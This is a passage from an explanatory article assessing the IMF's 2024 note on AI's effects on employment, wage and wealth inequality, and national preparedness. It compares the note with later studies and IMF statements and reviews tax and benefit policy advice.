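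This is the most direct test so far of the 2024 classification, and the main result is what the classification predicts. But employment in low-exposure occupations, where AI should have had the least effect, was also about 4 to 5 percent lower one year and three years after the skills appeared, though not significantly lower at other times. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in other occupations may have spread to these, perhaps because people who lose office jobs spend less locally.

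The 3.6 percent is also a difference between areas, so it does not mean that 3.6 percent of vulnerable jobs in the United States have disappeared. Some of the work may have moved elsewhere. Because the data stop in 2023, the five-year estimate can only come from places where AI skills had appeared by 2018, well before ChatGPT. It is evidence about an earlier generation of AI, and today's systems could have larger or different effects.

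The same note reports that between 2019 and 2023, vacancies for low-complementarity jobs grew more slowly than those for high-complementarity jobs in areas where more firms had adopted AI by 2019. The difference was 2.5 percent for a gap in adoption about as large as that between Boston and Portland, Oregon. This again supports the classification, but the measure of adoption is based on firms' use of AI in 2016 to 2018.

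Jaumotte and colleagues cite a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms since ChatGPT's release. Employment was stable or growing among more experienced workers in the same occupations and in less exposed occupations. A second American study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), found that firms adopting generative AI were hiring fewer entry-level workers.

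These findings fit the note's warning about stepping stones much better than its warning about older workers. They also show a limit of the classification, which gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old one have the same exposure and complementarity, yet employers appear from the payroll data to have treated them very differently. One plausible reason is that beginners do more of the routine tasks that AI can take over, while experienced staff decide what needs doing and check the results. Older workers might still have trouble if they lost their jobs, but so far the fall has been among the young.

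In France, by contrast, Aghion and others (2025) found that firms adopting AI were more likely to expand hiring of several types of worker. Jaumotte and colleagues reply that this leaves out competitors that may have lost customers to the adopting firms and cut jobs as a result. That is a fair objection, although it shows only that the total effect could be negative. A study of adopting firms alone therefore can't show how AI affects employment across a whole region.

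The IMF's research on Asia and the Pacific has since found that employer demand fell by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations, while demand grew for workers who can use AI. Georgieva reported this in an October 2026 blog post, where she also wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Both statements can be true if the first is about hiring and the second is about total employment. If an occupation normally replaces a tenth of its workers each year, and employers hire 10 percent fewer people while nobody else leaves, the occupation shrinks by only 1 percent in a year. That would be hard to notice in national statistics, but people looking for their first job would notice it much sooner.

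Georgieva's summary does not separate high- from low-complementarity occupations, so the 10 percent figure can't show whether the note was right about which exposed jobs are safer. Given the American payroll results, her statement about the job market is too broad if it includes young people in exposed occupations, but it is easier to defend as a description of total employment.

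## What did the note say about inequality, and what did it advise governments to do?

Whether AI makes people richer or poorer depends partly on wages, investment and who owns the firms that profit, so it can't be predicted from exposure scores alone. Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore built a model of an economy with AI and fitted it to the United Kingdom, where exposure is high. In the model, the effect on pay inequality depends on how much AI helps high earners do their jobs.

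### How the model works

In the model, output comes from many tasks that either workers or capital (here, AI and the computers it runs on) can do. AI changes incomes in three ways: capital takes over some tasks from workers, demand shifts towards high-complementarity occupations, and workers become more productive, mainly in those occupations.

Three of the note's eight authors later published the model in full. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, give this production function:

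$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}\prod_{z}(\psi_z\, l_z)^{(1-\alpha_z)\,\eta_z}$$

Y is the country's output, K is its stock of capital and A is a general productivity term. The model sorts workers into groups by income, and z stands for each group in turn, with l for the amount of labour it supplies. The exponent α is capital's share of national income, so the labour share is 1 − α. Each channel changes one parameter:

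| Channel | Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | α<sub>z</sub> rises | Share of the group's tasks that capital does |
| Complementarity | η<sub>z</sub> rises for some groups and falls for others | Weight of the group's work in total output |
| Productivity | ψ<sub>z</sub> rises | How much each worker in the group produces |

A group's pay then depends on how many tasks it keeps, how much weight its work has, and how large the economy is:

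$$w_z = (1-\alpha_z)\,\frac{\eta_z}{l_z}\,Y$$

If capital's share of a group's tasks rises from 40 to 50 percent, that change alone cuts the group's pay by a sixth. If output also rises by 10 percent, the loss shrinks to about 8 percent. If, in addition, the weight of the group's work rises by 10 percent because AI complements it, pay ends up about 1 percent higher than before.

The pay formula doesn't include the productivity parameter, ψ. If lawyers become more productive, Y rises, and everyone's pay rises with it by the same percentage, including the pay of cleaners who never use AI. Productivity gains reach all workers in the model because of the equation the economists chose, so this result isn't a finding about AI.

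### The three scenarios

In all three scenarios, Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that the labour share falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. They spread the loss across workers according to their exposure to AI. Here they counted only the most exposed 30 percent of working hours, rather than every job with above-median exposure, so that they could compare AI with earlier automation.

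| Result | Low complementarity | High complementarity | High complementarity and high productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Up almost 10% | Up almost 10% | Up 16% |
| Total income of low earners | No figure stated | Down 2% | Up 2% |
| Total income of top earners | Up, no figure stated | Up almost 8% | Up almost 14% |
| Inequality of labour income | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wealth inequality | Rises | Rises | Rises |

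Pay becomes more equal when complementarity is low, because high earners do most of the exposed work and so lose the most tasks. When complementarity is high, demand for their remaining work usually rises enough to make up for the lost tasks. Because the weights must add up to 1, this demand comes at the expense of other occupations, and low earners end up worse off even though the country as a whole is richer.

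Wealth inequality rises because AI increases demand for capital, which raises the return on it, and rich households own most of the capital. Interest rates go up by almost 0.4 percentage points in every scenario. Top earners' total income therefore rises even when their pay falls.

This result depends more on the model's assumptions than it appears to. All three scenarios include the same shift of income from labour to capital, so they don't confirm the result independently. In the published version, only 10 percent of households can invest in capital markets, while the rest earn a lower, risk-free rate. The model also limits the supply of capital by giving households a chance of losing all their wealth in any year. Without a limit like this, new investment would push the return back down. It is realistic to assume that the rich own more shares and that capital is limited, but these assumptions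 made a rise in wealth inequality almost certain.

### What the model leaves out

Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed, rather than predicted, how much work AI will take over. They based the assumption on the whole historical fall of 5.5 points, which attributes all of it to technology, though they acknowledge that trade, higher profit margins and weaker unions also contributed. They also assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and compared the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted.

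The 16 percent rise in output also follows almost directly from an assumption. The economists set the productivity gain so that workers' productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster per year for ten years, a figure at the low end of estimates from studies of firms. This compounds to about 16 percent, and output rises by about as much because the number of workers in the model is fixed.

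The model can't show unemployment. Everyone supplies the same amount of labour and stays in the same group, so, as Rockall and colleagues put it, workers "will be displaced from tasks but not from jobs". A clerk whose work AI takes over simply earns less. The model may therefore omit the largest losses, since in the calculations of lifetime earnings for Brazil and the UK, the outcome depended mostly on whether displaced workers found another job. The finding that all workers gain in the third scenario assumes that they all keep working.

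*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), a second IMF staff discussion note published five months later, does include unemployment. It models a surge of automation in one part of the economy, where employment falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Wages across the economy eventually rise by about 15 percent, and unemployment ends up lower than at the start. In the meantime, unemployment rises while people move to other work, and those without jobs have to cut their spending substantially. With a shock similar to the January note's, the model produces a similar rise in output. Leaving out unemployment therefore seems to make little difference to estimates of long-run output, but it misses much of the hardship people face during the transition.

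Taxes and benefits don't respond to AI in the January note's model either, so its scenarios show what might happen if governments did nothing new. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that governments' choices about taxes, benefits and who owns the rights to AI will ultimately shape the distribution of income and wealth.

### What changed in the published version

Rockall and colleagues kept the British data, the three channels and the 5.5 points. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything. For comparison, the table includes their estimate for past automation.

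| Version | Fall in labour share, points | Output | Average wages | Wage Gini, points | Wealth Gini, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1980–2014 | 5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI without complementarity | 5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI with complementarity | 5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI with complementarity and higher productivity | 5.5 | +12.2% | +1.6% | −0.22 | +7.16 |
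| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | 10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% | −3.91 | +13.67 |

The most important change is in the wage column. The January note warned that strong complementarity would make pay more unequal, but in the published version pay becomes very slightly more equal even with complementarity. A weaker assumed boost for high earners would explain the difference. The complementarity index can't be used to tell which version is right, because it ranks occupations and doesn't measure how much demand for them will grow. The published version still supports the note's conclusion about wealth, but the note's warning about wages now looks like one possibility among several.

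Average wages hardly rise in most versions of the model, even though output grows by about a tenth. If workers receive £58.50 of every £100 of output before AI, they receive 53 percent of £110.60 afterwards, which is £58.60. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The January note's statement that incomes could rise for most workers depends on a productivity gain large enough to outweigh the fall in workers' share of output.

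The fall in the labour share in the table's last row is a result of the model. Firms adopt AI where it saves them money, and they save most by automating the work of highly paid employees, so they adopt far more of it. The size of the fall still depends on an assumption that the cost of adopting AI drops by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014.

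### How much growth does the IMF expect now?

In October 2026, Georgieva wrote that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, or about 5 percent in total. The January note estimated a gain of 10 to 16 percent, and most of the gain in its top scenario also comes within ten years. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because Georgieva's is for the world and the note's is for a rich country that has adopted AI as far as it can. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries.

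According to Reuters' *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026), an IMF paper for the European Union's finance ministers that September gave an even lower estimate for Europe, a productivity gain of about 1 percent over five years. Europe has many jobs exposed to AI, so the IMF now seems to expect a much slower gain than in the January note's top scenario. The note's figures for the eventual gain could still be right if firms take longer than ten years to adopt AI.

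Other economists' estimates differ by far more than this. Brollo and colleagues cite Acemoglu (2024), who expected AI to add only 1 to 2 percent to output over ten years, and research by Korinek and Suh in which output could double in 15 years. There is now some evidence against the lowest estimates. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used data on how people use AI to value the time it already saves them at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more, but if they used half of it that way, the gain would already be 1.7 percent of GDP.

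Current growth figures don't help much in choosing between these estimates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that AI is lifting growth in countries in the technology supply chain. Georgieva attributes the present boost to spending on things like data centres and hardware, which would raise growth for a while even if AI never made anyone more productive.

### The AI Preparedness Index

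Whether a country gets these gains depends partly on whether its firms and workers can use AI. To compare countries, Cazzaniga and colleagues built the AI Preparedness Index, which covers 125 economies and four areas: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour market policies, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include expertise in science and technology, social protection, and how well laws adapt to digital businesses. The index measures readiness to adopt AI rather than invent it, so that low-income countries can be compared with the rest.

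The economists rescaled each indicator, x, to run from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best:

$$\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

They then averaged the indicators in each area with equal weights, and averaged the four area scores the same way. They note that equal weights could hide important weaknesses and that extreme values could distort the averages. As a check, they used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to set the weights within each area, and the results were almost identical.

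Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, which that check doesn't address. A country scoring 0.9 in two areas and 0.1 in the other two gets the same overall score, 0.5, as a country scoring 0.5 in all four. Yet Cazzaniga and colleagues argue that digital infrastructure is of limited use without a skilled workforce. If so, the first country is much less prepared than the second, and the scores for separate areas are more useful than the overall score.

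The rescaling also makes it misleading to say that one country is several times as prepared as another. Georgieva cites the index for her statement that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries", but the index can show only that the gap is large, not that it is threefold. If the worst country had 20 on an indicator, low-income countries averaged 30 and advanced economies averaged 50, the advanced economies' rescaled score would be three times as high, although they would have less than twice as much of what the indicator measures.

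### What the note advised

Cazzaniga and colleagues call digital infrastructure and human capital the foundations of preparedness, and advise countries that lack them to invest in them first. Advanced economies and the better-prepared emerging markets, which mostly have these foundations already, should focus on innovation and on regulation that builds trust in AI. They advise all countries to provide safety nets and retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, and call for international cooperation on ethics and data security.

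To support this order of priorities, the economists compared each area of the index with the share of workers in information and communications in 142 countries. In low-income countries, that share is strongly correlated with digital infrastructure and human capital. In advanced economies, it is most strongly correlated with regulation, followed by innovation.

These correlations don't show that investing in one area before another would help a country adopt AI. A large technology sector may lead a government to build better networks and write better laws, or a growing economy may produce all three. Employment in the technology sector is a poor measure of AI use, since hospitals and banks can use AI heavily without belonging to that sector. The correlation with infrastructure might be weaker in rich countries only because nearly all of them have good infrastructure, which would leave little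 variation to measure.

The order still makes sense, because people need electricity and an internet connection to use a chatbot. But infrastructure and skills may not be enough. Fan and Nguyen found that policy and regulatory readiness also affect the spread of AI, and that people in developing countries face a further barrier where English is not an official language. Cerutti and colleagues concluded that better preparedness and access would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries' gains from AI but were unlikely to close it.

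The note tells governments roughly which areas to work on, but not what to do next or how to pay for it. It includes no costs, targets or timetable, and recommends no particular benefit or retraining scheme. It advises low-income countries to spend their limited money on "high-return projects", but doesn't identify any.

### The IMF's later advice on taxes and benefits

Brollo and colleagues gave much more specific advice. They recommended extending unemployment insurance to more workers, including the self-employed, and considering wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. In their simulations, raising unemployment benefits temporarily when unemployment rose worked better than raising them permanently, because permanent increases discouraged people from looking for work.

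They also had evidence from the United States, where industrial robots reduced wages between 2000 and 2007. Wages fell about two-thirds less in states with more generous unemployment benefits, perhaps because people had time to find jobs that suited them. The benefits did not affect employment. Generous states may differ from others in ways the study did not capture, and displaced office workers may fare differently from displaced factory workers. Even so, this evidence is stronger than what the January note had for its advice on safety nets.

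The researchers advised against a special tax on AI because officials would struggle to define which software replaces workers, and firms could relabel it or move it abroad. In their own model, however, a temporary tax on automation made people better off when losing a job was costly enough. They also advised against paying everyone a benefit for now, because job losses were not widespread and existing safety nets protect people more cheaply in most advanced economies. They thought governments would need such payments if AI made much human work unnecessary.

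Instead of taxing AI, they wanted governments to reconsider tax breaks that reward firms for replacing workers. They also wanted governments to tax income from capital more effectively, for example by raising taxes on capital gains and enforcing existing rules. In the early 1980s, advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates. By 2018, the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher.

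Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue shared equally among households. It lowered the wealth Gini by 3.74 points, but average wages fell by 11.8 percent and output by 26.9 percent, which would leave the economy producing about 12 percent less than it did before AI. This is hard to believe as a forecast, since rich countries have taxed capital for decades, and more heavily in the 1980s than in 2018. The simulated tax also differs somewhat from what Brollo and colleagues proposed, because a tax on capital gains or monopoly profits need not raise the cost of every computer a firm buys. The simulation is a reason to choose capital taxes carefully, but it isn't a good estimate of how much they would reduce output and wages.

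In 2026, Georgieva put more emphasis on public finances. The Irish Times reported her warning that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital, and in a blog post that week she added that this could erode the tax base. On the January note's assumptions, the direct loss would be modest. If 5.5 percent of national income moved from labour to capital, and capital was taxed at a rate 10 points lower, governments would lose about 0.6 percent of national income. Output growth of 10 percent would more than make up for that. The risk to public finances is greater if the labour share falls sharply before output grows, or if governments have to support many unemployed people in the meantime.

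Georgieva also advised governments to review their medium-term budgets with AI in mind and to make sure that taxes neither favour nor impede automation too much. Much of her other advice covered matters that the January note had barely touched, such as electricity supply, cyberattacks on banks and the risk of a crash in AI investments. For Europe, according to Reuters, the IMF recommended investing in cross-border power grids and completing the EU's single market, which it expected to spread the gains more evenly.
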